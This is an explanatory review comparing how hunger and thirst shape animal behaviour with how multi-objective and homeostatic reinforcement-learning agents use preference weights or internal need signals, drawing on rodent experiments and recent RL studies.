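Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference to the type of learning. The salt lever was a signal, and the rats didn't have to do anything to get the salt. Robinson and Berridge argue that the brain can recalculate how attractive such a signal is from the animal's current state, while the choice of an action often depends on remembering how good its result was. But they also cite an older experiment in which sodium-depleted rats pressed more on a lever that had previously earned them salt, so actions can sometimes change immediately too.

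The LessWrong essay puts more emphasis on distance from the reward. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. A rat working for food has to press a lever, walk to the food tray, open a flap and start eating. The essay proposes that predictions about the body, such as imminent saltiness, fade over even a few seconds and steps, whereas learned values extend much further back from the reward.

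Balleine's 1992 experiment offers some support for this. Rats trained while hungry pressed the lever often when full, but didn't go on to open the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. According to the essay, the smell of food behind the flap might explain this, but a more systematic study in 1995 also found less need for incentive learning close to the reward. Baltz and colleagues relied on a similar difference in their task. Their mice had to press one lever to gain access to a second, and the researchers measured presses on the first because it is less sensitive to general changes in motivation than the one next to the reward.

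If distance from the reward is the explanation, hunger has a strong effect at the flap and a weak one at the lever. An ordinary weight-conditioned policy receives the same weights at every step, so its designer would have to add something to make their effect weaker at steps further from the reward.

### Signals that run ahead of the body

Water takes time to get from the mouth to the blood. If thirst depended only on how much water was in the blood, an animal would drink too much. Suppose it is 5 units short of water, drinks 1 unit a minute, and each unit reaches the blood 10 minutes after it is swallowed. The shortfall in the blood doesn't reach zero until minute 15. By then the animal has swallowed 15 units, and 10 of them haven't reached the blood yet. An animal that keeps track of what it has swallowed can stop after 5 minutes.

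Salt appetite shows this kind of anticipation. Uchida and colleagues model an experiment on three groups of sodium-depleted mice. One group received no treatment, a second got salt water into the stomach before the test, and a third got a strong salty taste in the mouth during it. The salty taste reduced how much the mice drank, while the salt in the stomach had no clear effect, even though it was on its way to correcting the deficit.

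In the researchers' simulation, the agents also judge a drink by its taste. The third group's agents receive the taste whatever they do, so doing nothing becomes almost as rewarding as drinking, and they drink less even though their need hasn't fallen. A lower weight on salt would also reduce drinking, so the amount the mice drink can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Brain recordings provide more direct evidence that the need signal changes before the body's deficit does. In mice, the neurons that promote hunger become less active when a hungry animal detects food, before it has eaten any. Thirst neurons become less active soon after a mouse starts drinking, well before the water has diluted its blood. A weight calculated from the body's present deficit would not reflect either change. A weight calculated from the deficit minus the expected intake would reflect both, but whatever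 supplies the weight would then need to predict the effects of eating and drinking.

*A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (2024) separates an animal's need for food from its motivation to pursue it. In one test, mice learned over two days where to find a chocolate-flavoured snack. On the third day, the researchers timed when a door opened, when the mouse left its shelter, when it reached the top of a bridge and when it first touched the food. On each trial the mouse can't eat until it touches the food, so earlier changes in its neurons must come largely from what it expects and does.

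In another test, hungry mice saw stripes that had previously signaled food. They began to search but gave up when they found none, though they needed food as much as before. A weight-conditioned policy can easily reproduce this if the weight represents need and the state includes whether food is available. The weight on food stays high, but the agent stops searching because searching no longer leads to food.

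### Hunger and thirst that an experimenter switches on

In the experiments so far, the need signal came from the animal's body or from drugs that imitate a bodily shortage. Researchers can also directly activate the neurons that signal need, which is close to setting the animal's weights from outside.

Mamaligas and colleagues modified the hunger neurons of five mice so that a drug would activate those neurons. The mice had free access to food and water before the test. They completed 22% of the food trials after an injection of salt water and 65% after the drug, although the drug had not made their bodies any shorter of energy. Another group of mice completed 68% after a night without food.

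The effect was specific to food. On the researchers' scale, the dopamine neurons' average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to about 6.1, while their response to the water tone didn't change significantly. The total response to the food tone was larger than after a real night without food. A weight-conditioned policy predicts the main result, since raising the weight on food should increase the pursuit of food whatever the reason for the rise.

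The experiment doesn't show whether artificial hunger would work without incentive learning, because the mice had learned the task while slightly short of both food and water and so had already eaten the pellets while hungry. The dopamine recordings also complicate any model in which food and water have entirely separate dopamine neurons. In mice short of food, 72% of the recorded neurons responded to both tones, and in mice short of water, 62% did. The selective effect of hunger probably arises before the signals reach these neurons.

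Richman and colleagues did the equivalent for thirst by activating thirst neurons with ten-second bursts of light, which worked on both sated and hungry mice. Two sated mice, which had been ignoring the signal that food and water were available, began to choose water during some of the 63 bursts. These mice and the two hungry ones kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

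A weight input would explain why the mice turned to water, but not why they kept choosing it after the burst. If the policy depends only on the present situation and the present weights, the agent should return to its earlier behaviour as soon as the weights return to their earlier values. The thirst neurons could have remained active after the burst, or the burst could have started a process that outlasts their activity. Richman and colleagues favour the second explanation, and they found a similar persistence in mice with real needs.

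### Hungry and thirsty at once

In their main experiment, Richman and colleagues let 15 mice that were short of both food and water choose between a food spout and a water spout, placed within equal reach. An odour signalled that both were available, and each mouse got the one it first licked towards. The mice made hundreds of choices over 22 sessions, until they had had enough of both.

The mice chose the same spout many times in a row and then suddenly switched. They didn't follow any of three simple strategies: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, always serving the greater need (which would make them alternate regularly once the two were level), or choosing at random. After any given choice there was about a 6% chance that the run would end, however long it had already lasted, so an average run was about 16 choices long. Mice that were free to move around also ate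 and drank in runs.

The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water, but its previous choice predicted its next one much better than its needs did. When hunger and thirst were roughly equal, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time.

A policy that always takes the option with the higher weighted sum would act like the strategy of serving the greater need. It would switch to food as soon as a drink made hunger the greater need, and a little food would send it back to water. Choosing randomly, with probabilities that depend only on the weights, wouldn't help. When the needs were equal, both options would be equally likely at every choice, and the average run would be two choices long instead of 16. To get longer runs, the designer would have to give the policy a memory of what it was just doing and a tendency to continue.

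Recordings from seven of the mice suggest that this tendency is more than a habit of repeating the last movement. In the second before the odour arrived, about 20% of the recorded neurons, spread over many parts of the brain, carried information about the mouse's next choice. Neural activity predicted the choice as well after trials with no reward as after trials with food or water, so the signal wasn't simply an after-effect of the last reward.

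Richman and colleagues model the brain's state as a point that drifts across a landscape with a low region for each goal. Hunger and thirst reshape the landscape, and random noise occasionally pushes the point from one region to another. In this model, needs make some goals more likely and more stable, but the animal's current goal is a separate quantity with its own history. A weight-conditioned policy has an input that can represent the needs, but it has nothing that corresponds to the current goal unless a designer adds it.

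The task may exaggerate how all-or-nothing the mice's behavior is, since they could take only one reward at a time. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond yes or no* describes research in which people's brains continuously balanced competing goals instead of settling on one. An animal that could make partial progress towards food and water together might also behave less abruptly than Richman and colleagues' mice.

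### Does the brain compute a weighted sum?

Most of these experiments compare two levels of need without also varying the size of the reward. They can show that need affects choice, but not how the brain combines need with reward size. Suppose hunger raises the weight on food from 1 to 3. If the brain multiplies a portion's basic value by this weight, a portion with a basic value of 2 gains 4, and a portion with a basic value of 4 gains 8. If it adds a bonus for hunger, as in Robinson and Berridge's model, both portions gain the same amount. A hungry animal would choose food more often in either case, so researchers would have to vary hunger and portion size together and measure whether hunger adds more value to larger portions.

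Uchida and colleagues' model includes another alternative, in which one group of brainstem neurons subtracts a constant from the value of drinking salt water only at the moment of choice, leaving the learned value unchanged. Silencing the neurons removes the subtraction, so the agent drinks more salt water, as it might if its weight on salt had increased.

Measurements of need have a similar problem. Richman and colleagues defined a mouse's thirst at any point as the amount of water it would collect from then until it stopped. This is sensible when need can't be measured directly, but the measure comes from the same behaviour that the need is supposed to explain. Even if a mouse's choices follow this measure, we can't conclude that its brain holds a matching number and multiplies by it.

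Measurements of brain activity also don't show whether the effects of the salt lever and the sodium shortage add or multiply. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recently active neurons. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, the protein rose by 1,700% when sodium-depleted rats saw the lever, compared with rats in a normal state. Depletion alone produced smaller increases, in fewer areas. But the researchers list no group that saw the lever in a normal state, so the effect of the lever alone is unknown.

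A weighted sum would also need a common currency, a single scale for comparing food and water. Brain scans of people show that judging food and judging more abstract desirable things involve some of the same regions near the front of the brain. *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses* (2026) reports this overlap but warns against inferring that the two kinds of desire work in the same way. Nor does the overlap establish a common scale, since the same region can carry out two calculations on different scales.

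## Tests of agents given weights from outside

Richman and colleagues had to estimate a mouse's thirst from the same choices that thirst was supposed to explain. With an artificial agent, the experimenter sets the weights, runs the agent and measures how much of each goal it achieves, so a test can show directly whether changing the weights has the intended effect. Often it does, but some goals barely respond to their weights, and a few respond in the wrong direction.

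### How agents learn to use the weights

De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe the usual training procedure. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a random weight vector. The policy receives the weights at every step, along with its observation of the scene. A second network, the critic, receives the same inputs and predicts how much reward is still to come, separately for each goal.

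For each goal, the program then calculates the advantage, which is the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted. If an action brought 3 units more food than predicted and 1 unit less water, and the episode's weights were 0.8 for food and 0.2 for water, the combined advantage is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. The program therefore makes that action more likely in that situation. With the weights swapped, the combined advantage is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the program makes the action less likely. Because the same experience changes the policy in opposite ways under the two sets of weights, the network can do well in both kinds of episode only if it learns to use the weights.

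De las Heras Molins and colleagues add these steps to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. They also train a version that combines the advantages in the same way but doesn't give the networks the weights as input. This version can't adapt to the weights, so it learns a single compromise that does best on average across all of them.

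Yang and colleagues introduced envelope Q-learning in 2019. The agent chooses its actions directly from the values it has learned, without a separate policy network.

### Good scores for agents that ignore their weights

Researchers usually judge these agents by the full set of results they produce under many weight vectors. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the set matches or beats, which is an area when there are two goals. To calculate expected utility, researchers draw many weight vectors, find the result in the set that scores highest under each one, and average those scores.

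Neither measure depends on which weights led to which result. Suppose an agent collects 9 units of food and 1 of water when food has the higher weight, and 1 of food and 9 of water when water does. Its hypervolume is 9 + 9 − 1 = 17, and its expected utility, over evenly spread weights, is 7. A second agent ignores its weights and always collects 7 of each. Its expected utility is also 7, but its hypervolume is 49. A third agent collects 1 of food and 9 of water when food has the higher weight, and 9 of food and 1 of water when water does. It produces the same two results as the first agent, so it gets the same scores.

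Some studies instead score each weight vector by the result it produced. This lowers the third agent's score to 3, but the second agent still scores 7 even though it ignores its weights.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They compared a weight-conditioned agent with two that couldn't see the weights: the version described above and an ordinary PPO agent with a single total reward. The agents played Tetris, a version of Snake with many competing snakes, and a simplified multiplayer battle game (MOBA) in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's bases. For each method and game, they trained 30 agents from different random starting points. They chose the best runs by game performance and by total reward under equal weights, then tested them on 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

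In Snake and the MOBA, the ordinary PPO agent had the highest hypervolume and expected utility. In Tetris, the weight-conditioned agent had the highest of both, but its expected utility was only slightly higher, at 5.82 compared with 5.68 and 5.71 for the agents that couldn't see the weights.

### Comparing the order of weights and results

The researchers therefore add a rank correlation for each goal. They rank the 30 weight vectors by their weight on that goal, rank the results by how much of the goal the agent achieved, and compare the two orders. A score of 1 means the orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means more weight always brought less of the goal.

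| Game | Goal | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | clearing several lines at once | 0.874 |
| Tetris | dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| Tetris | rotating pieces | 0.695 |
| Snake | eating food | −0.160 |
| Snake | eating the remains of other snakes | −0.655 |
| Snake | avoiding collisions | 0.959 |
| MOBA | avoiding death | 0.520 |
| MOBA | gaining experience points | 0.737 |
| MOBA | destroying enemy towers | 0.056 |

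The results for food and towers are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The Tetris agent responds to all three of its weights. The Snake agent avoids collisions when its weights favor doing so, but it eats fewer remains as the weight on eating them increases.

The researchers suspect that the design of the reward is at fault, and the sizes of the rewards make this plausible. The reward is 0.01 for remains and 0.1 for food, so a snake should prefer remains only when their weight is more than ten times the weight on food. The penalty for a collision is 1. When nearly all the weight is on remains, the total reward is tiny, which may leave the agent with too little to learn from. A weight of 0.5 gives a goal half of the influence only if the rewards are on comparable scales, so here the designer has to solve the problem of a common currency.

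Rank correlation measures order, not size, so an agent whose food intake rose steadily from 5.00 to only 5.01 as the weight on food increased would score a perfect 1. With three goals, even an ideal agent may score less than 1, because the amount of food it should collect also depends on how the remaining weight is divided between the other two. The results come from selected runs, so they show what a good agent can do rather than how a typical one behaves.

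Weight-conditioned agents can also perform worse than ordinary ones. In the MOBA, the ordinary agent's hypervolume was 1.33 and the weight-conditioned agent's was 0.37. The likely reason is that the weight-conditioned agent had to practise many trade-offs in a fixed number of steps, so it learned each one less well. The extra input is probably not the cause, because the version that trained on varied weights without seeing them scored 0.34.

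### Steering robots and trucks

Changing one weight can also disturb other goals. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, measured this with simulated humanoid robots that had to balance five aspects of walking style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They raised one weight at a time from 0.05 to 0.95, recording how steeply that goal's score rose and how much the other four scores changed on average, in either direction.

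They also varied when in training the program combines the goals. It can add up the weighted rewards at once, so that the critic predicts only their total, or it can keep the goals separate until after the critic's predictions, as in the procedure above. A slope of 1 would mean that a goal went from the bottom of its scale to the top as its weight rose from 0 to 1. In the first of two simulators, early combination gave a slope of 0.45 for the goal whose weight changed and 0.29 for the others. Late combination gave 0.23 and 0.11, a weaker response with proportionally smaller side effects. In the second simulator, the slopes were 0.51 and 0.40 for early combination and 0.49 and 0.35 for late, so combining late reduced the side effects while barely weakening the intended effect.

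Results varied widely between goals, which the averages don't show. With late combination in the first simulator, the slope for smoothness was only 0.009. The higher of two smoothness weights produced the smoother walk 53% of the time, which is close to chance. With early combination, the slope rose to 0.165, but the same change in weight also changed scores on the other goals by 0.375 on average.

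Part of this spillover occurs because the weights sum to one. Raising the weight on smoothness lowers the other four, so a policy that works as intended should do less for those goals. The measure can't separate this from unintended side effects, but it is still useful for comparing training methods because every method faced the same changes in weights.

Steering was much harder with more goals. In a preliminary test on a driving simulator with nine goals, early combination gave a slope of 0.003 for the goal itself and 0.022 for the others, so changing a goal's weight affected the other goals much more than that goal. The best of the three methods gave slopes of 0.026 and 0.025, so a weight affected its own goal only slightly more than the others.

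Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, tested only two competing goals and got much clearer results. Their humanoid robot has to follow walking commands but also yield when someone pushes or pulls it. In simulation, they commanded it to walk forwards while a force pushed it back, using 21 settings of the weights. As the weight on commands rose, the robot followed them more closely and yielded less, and the change was fairly smooth. They then ran the policy on a real robot with the weight on commands set to zero. A pull of about 10 newtons was enough to lead this robot along, whereas leading a robot trained only to follow commands took more than 25.

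When the robot was commanded to walk forwards and was pushed from the side, it walked diagonally. Unlike Richman and colleagues' mice, it could serve both goals with one movement, so its behaviour could change gradually with its weights.

Training on a range of weights didn't make this robot worse at staying upright. In 20 simulated trials with sudden pushes of 40 newtons, the command-following robot avoided falling 45% of the time, and the weight-conditioned robot avoided falling 85% to 100% of the time, depending on its weights. But the command-following robot had never been rewarded for yielding, so the advantage may come from that second goal rather than from the weights.

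A policy can also follow its weights and do something useless. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained a simulated lorry on three goals, all measured in euros: safety (including a reward for arriving), the driver's wages and the cost of energy. On an empty road, the two policies that used the least energy drove at less than 2 metres per second and covered under 400 metres of a 3,000-metre route before time ran out.

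Crawling is the right answer under some weights, so the fault lies with whoever chose them, not with the lorry. The slowest policy spent €0.16 on energy and €2.79 on wages and earned nothing for arriving. One that drove at about 21 metres per second spent €1.72 on energy and €2.02 on wages and earned €4.41 for arriving. With a weight of 0.8 on energy and 0.1 each on wages and arrival, and ignoring discounting, crawling scores about −0.41 and driving about −1.14.

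Designers guard against this by keeping some requirements out of the user's control. Pathare and colleagues' lorry has a filter that blocks unsafe lane changes under any weights. Huang and colleagues fixed the weight for walking in the right direction. Leng and colleagues' policy has a third weight, for balance, posture and energy use, which never fell below 1 in training.

### How training can narrow the range

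An agent can only learn to respond to weights that it practises on, and a common shortcut called hindsight relabelling can remove most of those weights from its training. Many algorithms store past experiences with the weights in force at the time and learn from them repeatedly. Hindsight relabelling replaces those weights with ones that match what the agent achieved. If the agent had equal weights but collected 3 units of food and 1 of water, the program stores the experience as though the weights had been 0.75 and 0.25. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this as a way to learn more from the same data.

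Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested hindsight relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, mostly walking robots. Relabelling worsened performance in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, by up to four standard deviations, and improved it in one. The other 16 showed no clear change.

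Relabelling comes from tasks in which an agent has to reach a place. An attempt that misses the target is still a valid example of how to get to wherever the agent ended up. With weights, the result may not be an example of anything worth copying. A hopping robot that should balance speed against energy use may shuffle forwards briefly and fall over, and relabelling treats the shuffle as what the user wanted. After many such episodes, the critic has trained only on the narrow range of weights that match the agent's early failures.

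Bonin and colleagues call the result preference coverage collapse. To measure it, they count a weight vector as abandoned if the agent achieves less than 90% of what an agent trained without relabelling achieves with the same weights. In the combinations that relabelling harmed, agents abandoned 69% of weight vectors on average. The usual warning signs may not appear, because in 34 of the 36 combinations the critic's prediction errors were smaller with the relabelled weights than with the original ones.

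Part of the harm in earlier versions came from a simpler fault in the standard formula, which sets negative results to zero. An energy cost is always negative, so an agent that earned 4 for speed and −2 for energy would get the new weights (1, 0) and could never learn from the relabelled experiences to save energy. Bonin and colleagues corrected this before counting the 19 harmed combinations.

The remedy is to keep some of the original weights. In one of the worst-affected combinations, relabelling all the experiences caused the collapse, but relabelling half did no harm. A 3:1 mixture of original to achieved weights restored 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and cut the abandoned share from 69% to 6%. All the tasks had only two or three goals, so it isn't known whether the same mixture works with more.

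Another approach changes what training rewards. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) add a term to the training objective that encourages the policy to act differently under different weights, which discourages an agent from ignoring them. But the third agent in the example above also meets this criterion, even though it did the opposite of what its weights specified, so the other parts of training have to teach the agent to respond to its weights correctly.

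The choice of weights to train on matters even without relabelling. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained language models with prompts that begin by telling the model to be, for example, 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Of the three ways of sampling weights they compared, sampling mostly balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. Their own method, which adjusts the sampling during training to favour the weights on which the model currently performs worst, matched or beat all three on both pairs.

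### Weights the agent has not practised

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, tested a language model on weights not used in training. They put the weights in front of each prompt and trained on 11 vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. Their method also penalises the model if its average rewards differ too much from the weight vector, so the weights serve partly as targets. They judged the answers with reward models, which are separate networks trained to predict human ratings.

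On the 11 training vectors, the balance between the two rewards followed the order of the weights perfectly. The model's performance didn't visibly drop on four random sets of new vectors. This is a modest test of generalisation, because with two goals and steps of 0.1, every possible weight is within 0.05 of one used in training, and He and colleagues describe it as a test of interpolation. A perfect order is also not hard to achieve, since a simpler method, which trains one model for each goal and blends their parameters in proportion to the weights, scored 1.00 on one pair of goals and 0.96 on the other.

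Pathare and colleagues' evaluation is broader. Their algorithm trains on weights where it predicts the most improvement, and they then tested 500 evenly spaced vectors, presumably including many that were not used in training. However, they report only the policies that had no collisions and that no other policy beat on every cost. On the empty road, 19 policies met both conditions, so it is unclear how well the lorry followed the rest of the 500 vectors.

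Lee and colleagues went further by training a model on one pair of goals, then changing only the opening instruction to name the other pair. The model still covered most of the range of trade-offs, and its answers varied four to five times as much as those of the original model given the same instructions. They conclude that it had learned to follow stated preferences. The test supports this, but both pairs included helpfulness, and a language model has already learned a good deal about what words such as "humour" mean. A game-playing agent that receives only a list of numbers has no such knowledge to use if one of the numbers comes to represent something new.

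The same researchers checked whether their model had merely learned to score well with the reward models used in training. They rescored its answers with reward models that had played no part in training, and it still outperformed the other methods. One of those methods had scored well with the original reward models but did very badly with the new ones. An agent can therefore appear to follow its weights when it has only learned the quirks of the reward models that score it.

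None of these tests uses a weight outside the range the agent was trained on, and Huang and colleagues leave such weights to future work. The weights are also never negative, so the tests include nothing like the change of sign in Robinson and Berridge's sodium-depleted rats.

### Weights that change during a run

Two of the studies change the weights while the agent is acting, much as thirst can rise in the middle of a meal. De las Heras Molins and colleagues ran their Tetris agent for 1,000 steps, about a minute of play. For the first 500 steps, they split the weight equally between dropping pieces quickly and clearing several lines at once, with none on rotation. They then moved all the weight to rotation, and the agent began to rotate its pieces much more often, without further training.

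The rewards changed after a short delay, which the researchers attribute to the network's memory of earlier steps. A policy with such a memory doesn't depend only on its present weights, so it could in principle learn to persist with a goal, as Richman and colleagues' mice did after the light went off. But a brief delay in a single game is much weaker persistence than the mice's long runs at one spout.

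Leng and colleagues changed their simulated robot's weights every four seconds during 12-second runs. The robot moved from one way of walking to another without falling. They also compared different settings on a real robot, but didn't report changing them during a run.

A network can therefore respond to new weights within moments, at least for some goals and within the range it was trained on, which matches one part of what hunger does. The agents' actions don't alter their weights, so this doesn't test regulation. To test that, a researcher would have to disturb some internal quantity and see whether the agent brought it back towards a setpoint, and the Tetris agent has no such quantity.

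## Simulated agents whose weights come from within

Several groups have built simulated agents whose behaviour changes an internal quantity that in turn affects what they do, much as eating reduces an animal's hunger. Some have needs that grow steadily until the agent meets them. Others have a body that must stay within limits, or a second network that learns to set the weights.

### Needs that grow until the agent meets them

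Shuvaev and colleagues designed the Four Demands task, which takes place on a grid of 36 squares divided into four square rooms. The rooms offer water, food, sleep and play. The agent has a need for each, and an unmet need rises by 1 at every step up to a ceiling, θ. When the agent enters a room, it earns a reward equal to its current need for what the room offers, and that need drops to zero. If the agent stays, the need begins to grow again.

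With a high ceiling, three simple routes give these rewards:

| Route | Rewards, step by step | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1/2 |
| Step back and forth between two rooms | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 |
| Circle through all four rooms, three steps in each | 9, 0, 1, 9, 0, 1, … | 10/3 |

Shuvaev and colleagues call the last route "migration". The agent is away from each room for nine steps, so it earns 9 on its return, then 0, then 1.

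A low ceiling removes the advantage of a long absence. With a ceiling of θ = 1, migration earns 1, 0 and 1 in each room, an average of 2/3, so alternating between two rooms is better. For ceilings between 1 and 9, migration earns (θ + 1)/3 per step. The agent can also alternate more slowly, waiting one extra step in one of the two rooms. Once the ceiling is at least 2, this earns 2, 0 and 2, an average of 4/3, so migration overtakes it at θ = 3.

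The researchers trained 41 networks, each with a different ceiling between 1 and 100. Each network received the agent's position and its four needs, and learned the value of moving in each direction or staying put. Training used the version of the Bellman equation in which the next step's needs depend on the action just taken. The networks learned the two-room route for low ceilings, the slower version for ceilings between about 1.7 and 3, and migration above that.

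These needs have several features of hunger that external weights lack. They grow with time and fall when the agent satisfies them, and training takes both changes into account. They also don't have to sum to one, so the network receives their severity as well as the balance between them.

### The same task with the needs hidden

In a second set of 41 runs, the researchers replaced the needs in the network's input with zeros, though the needs still grew, reset and determined the reward. Only one network learned to migrate, although migration was the best route in three-quarters of the simulations, according to an earlier version of the paper by Shuvaev and colleagues. Most of the networks moved back and forth between two rooms. Thirteen, all with high ceilings, did worse than an agent that moved at random. A random agent eventually enters a room it hasn't visited for a long time, and with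 a high ceiling it then collects a large reward.

The agent can migrate without observing its needs, because it can follow a loop of twelve squares around the centre of the grid on which its position alone determines the next step. Observing the needs helps it learn this route. If they are hidden, entering the same room brings a reward of 1 on one occasion and 9 on another for no visible reason, while stepping between two rooms reliably brings 1. A network that receives the needs can learn that a room is worth more after a long absence, so it can connect a long trip with the large reward at the end.

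The comparison covers only networks without memory. In this task the needs depend only on where the agent has been, so a network that stored its route could calculate them. An animal would find that harder, because its needs also depend on heat, exertion and illness.

### A ceiling outside the training range

The researchers also trained a single network on ceilings from 1 to 10, with θ as an additional input. It learned all three routes and switched between them as soon as θ changed. The ceiling is like an external weight, while the four needs still rise and fall with the agent's actions.

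They then gave this network a ceiling of 15, and it took a route it had not used before, migration with two extra steps in one of the rooms. This route earns 47/14 per step, or about 3.36, compared with 3.33 for ordinary migration. At a ceiling of 10 it would earn only 44/14, or about 3.14, so the network was not repeating a route that had been best during training.

This is stronger evidence of generalisation than any of the tests of externally weighted agents provides, because none of them went outside the training range. But it comes from one network tested at one new value, and the gain is less than 1%. The new route also isn't the best available, at least if later rewards count in full, because waiting two extra steps in all four rooms would earn 3.4.

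The new route also shows how these needs differ from hunger. The agent's need, averaged over all four needs and every step, is about 4.4 on this route and 3.8 on the ordinary one. The agent earns more because it lets its needs grow larger before meeting them. Nothing in the task discourages this, because unmet needs do no harm and the agent can't starve. A discounted reward for reducing drive would instead favour an agent that keeps its needs low.

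### Craving, errands and brain recordings

Shuvaev and colleagues used the same task to model addiction. They set the ceiling at 1 in three rooms and at 10 in the fourth, which stood for smoking. The trained agent spent most of its time near the smoking room and went in periodically. When the discount factor was 0.5, a reward ten steps away counted for 0.1% of its size, and the agent went back in as soon as it had left. With higher discount factors, it stayed away longer and let the craving build up.

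The researchers compare this to the way some smokers crave cigarettes more often than others. The simulation doesn't explain why the craving is so strong, because the researchers set its high maximum themselves, and it leaves out how cravings fade after a person quits. But it does show that an agent can respond correctly to its needs and still organise its behaviour around one of them, if that need can grow much larger than the others.

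In another experiment, a second network controlled the agent's motivations. The agent had to visit three out of ten cities by the shortest route. Its motivation was 1 for each city it still had to visit and 0 for the rest. When given the correct motivations, the agent took the shortest route in 82% of tests, and its routes were on average 3% longer than the shortest. The researchers then trained the second network, the manager, to update the motivations and pass them to the agent. Even a manager that learned only from whether the agent's rewards were positive or negative did almost as well, with routes 4% longer than the shortest.

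The program chooses the three cities, and the manager only learns to cross them off as the agent visits them. The motivation to visit a city never grows back, so it is more like an item on a shopping list than like hunger. The hierarchy could have more levels, with each manager getting its motivations from the one above, but someone would still have to supply the motivations at the top.

Shuvaev and colleagues also looked for a motivation signal in the ventral pallidum, a brain region that helps turn motivation into action. Three mice heard tones that predicted water, a puff of air or nothing. Water and air puffs came in separate blocks of trials, and the tone for "nothing" was the same in both, so any difference in the response to it reflected the type of block. Of the 149 neurons recorded, 55 became more active when the mice expected water and less active when they expected air. Another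 19 did the opposite.

An artificial network that received the tone and a motivation input of +1 or −1 developed opposing groups of units similar to those in the mice, and the units' baseline activity also shifted between blocks, as in the mice. When the researchers held the motivation input constant, the network still formed two groups, but the shift disappeared. The network matched the mice more closely when the researchers left its first layer untrained. The motivation input represents the type of block, which the experimenter sets, so it explains little about how thirst rises and falls.

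### Bodies that can starve or overeat

Deep homeostatic reinforcement learning uses no explicit weights. A neural network receives the agent's internal levels and its view of the outside world, and the reward is the fall in drive. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal this way in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. The animal has eight motorised joints and lives in a walled field with ten red and ten blue balls of food.

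The animal has two nutrient levels, each with a setpoint of zero. In the basic version, both fall slowly, and eating a ball raises the matching level by 0.1. An animal that starts at the setpoint and never eats dies after about five and a half simulated minutes, when its levels reach −1. It also dies if it overeats and a level reaches +1. Besides the two levels, the network receives 27 numbers describing the body's posture and movement and 40 describing the distance and direction of food.

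Drive is the sum of the two squared deviations from their setpoints, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. If an animal is 0.3 short of red nutrient, that shortage adds 0.09 to its drive. Eating a red ball reduces this to 0.04, which gives a reward of 5. At the setpoint, eating the same ball would give a reward of -1. The animal learned to walk because it couldn't reach food otherwise.

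To see whether these animals balance their diets as real ones do, the researchers borrowed a test from nutritional biology. Biologists give an animal a single unbalanced food and measure how much it eats. Suppose the ideal intake is 10 units each of red and blue, and the only food contains twice as much red as blue. There are several possible compromises:

- The animal can get as close as possible to the ideal, which means eating 12 red and 6 blue.
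- It can eat until the excess of red equals the shortage of blue, at about 13.3 and 6.7.
- It can take the full 10 of blue and ignore the resulting 20 of red.

Biologists have observed all three patterns in locusts. The simulated animals reproduced them, each under a different set of metabolic rules. The first pattern appeared when each nutrient had its own store, and the second when a surplus of one could make up for a shortage of the other. The third appeared when the body discarded any surplus of red and never ran short of it.

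Animals with separate stores ate more than the theory predicts when the test food was rich in red nutrient. The researchers suggest that this was a result of training, in which blue balls had always supplied blue nutrient. In the test, every ball contained the same red-heavy mixture, but an animal short of blue kept going to the blue balls, even though it already had too much red. It could respond at once to a new shortage, but it could not learn that the balls' contents had changed, because the researchers had stopped its learning before the test. Insects, by contrast, can learn within hours which smell or colour goes with a nutrient they lack.

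The weights in this study are in the drive function. The researchers weighted the squared deviation for blue up to 16 times as heavily as the one for red, and trained a new animal for each ratio. As the ratio rose, the animals tolerated larger errors in red and moved from the first pattern towards the third. In the example, a ratio of 16 to 1 moves the best compromise from 12 red and 6 blue to 18 red and 9 blue. The researchers left out conditions in which ten or fewer of 20 animals survived the test, so the results describe the more successful cases. The weights set how much a given shortage matters. They stay the same when the animal eats, and a user who wants a different balance has to train another animal.

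Of the designs in this section, the nutrition study's has the most in common with bodily hunger. It has setpoints and dangerous surpluses, and the animal can die if its needs go unmet. However, hunger doesn't weaken the animal, which walks as well when nearly starving as when well fed. By contrast, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* describes homeostatic agents as having a vulnerable body, meaning that a poor internal state makes it harder for them to look after themselves. Moving also doesn't use up the animal's nutrients, which fall at the same rate whatever it does.

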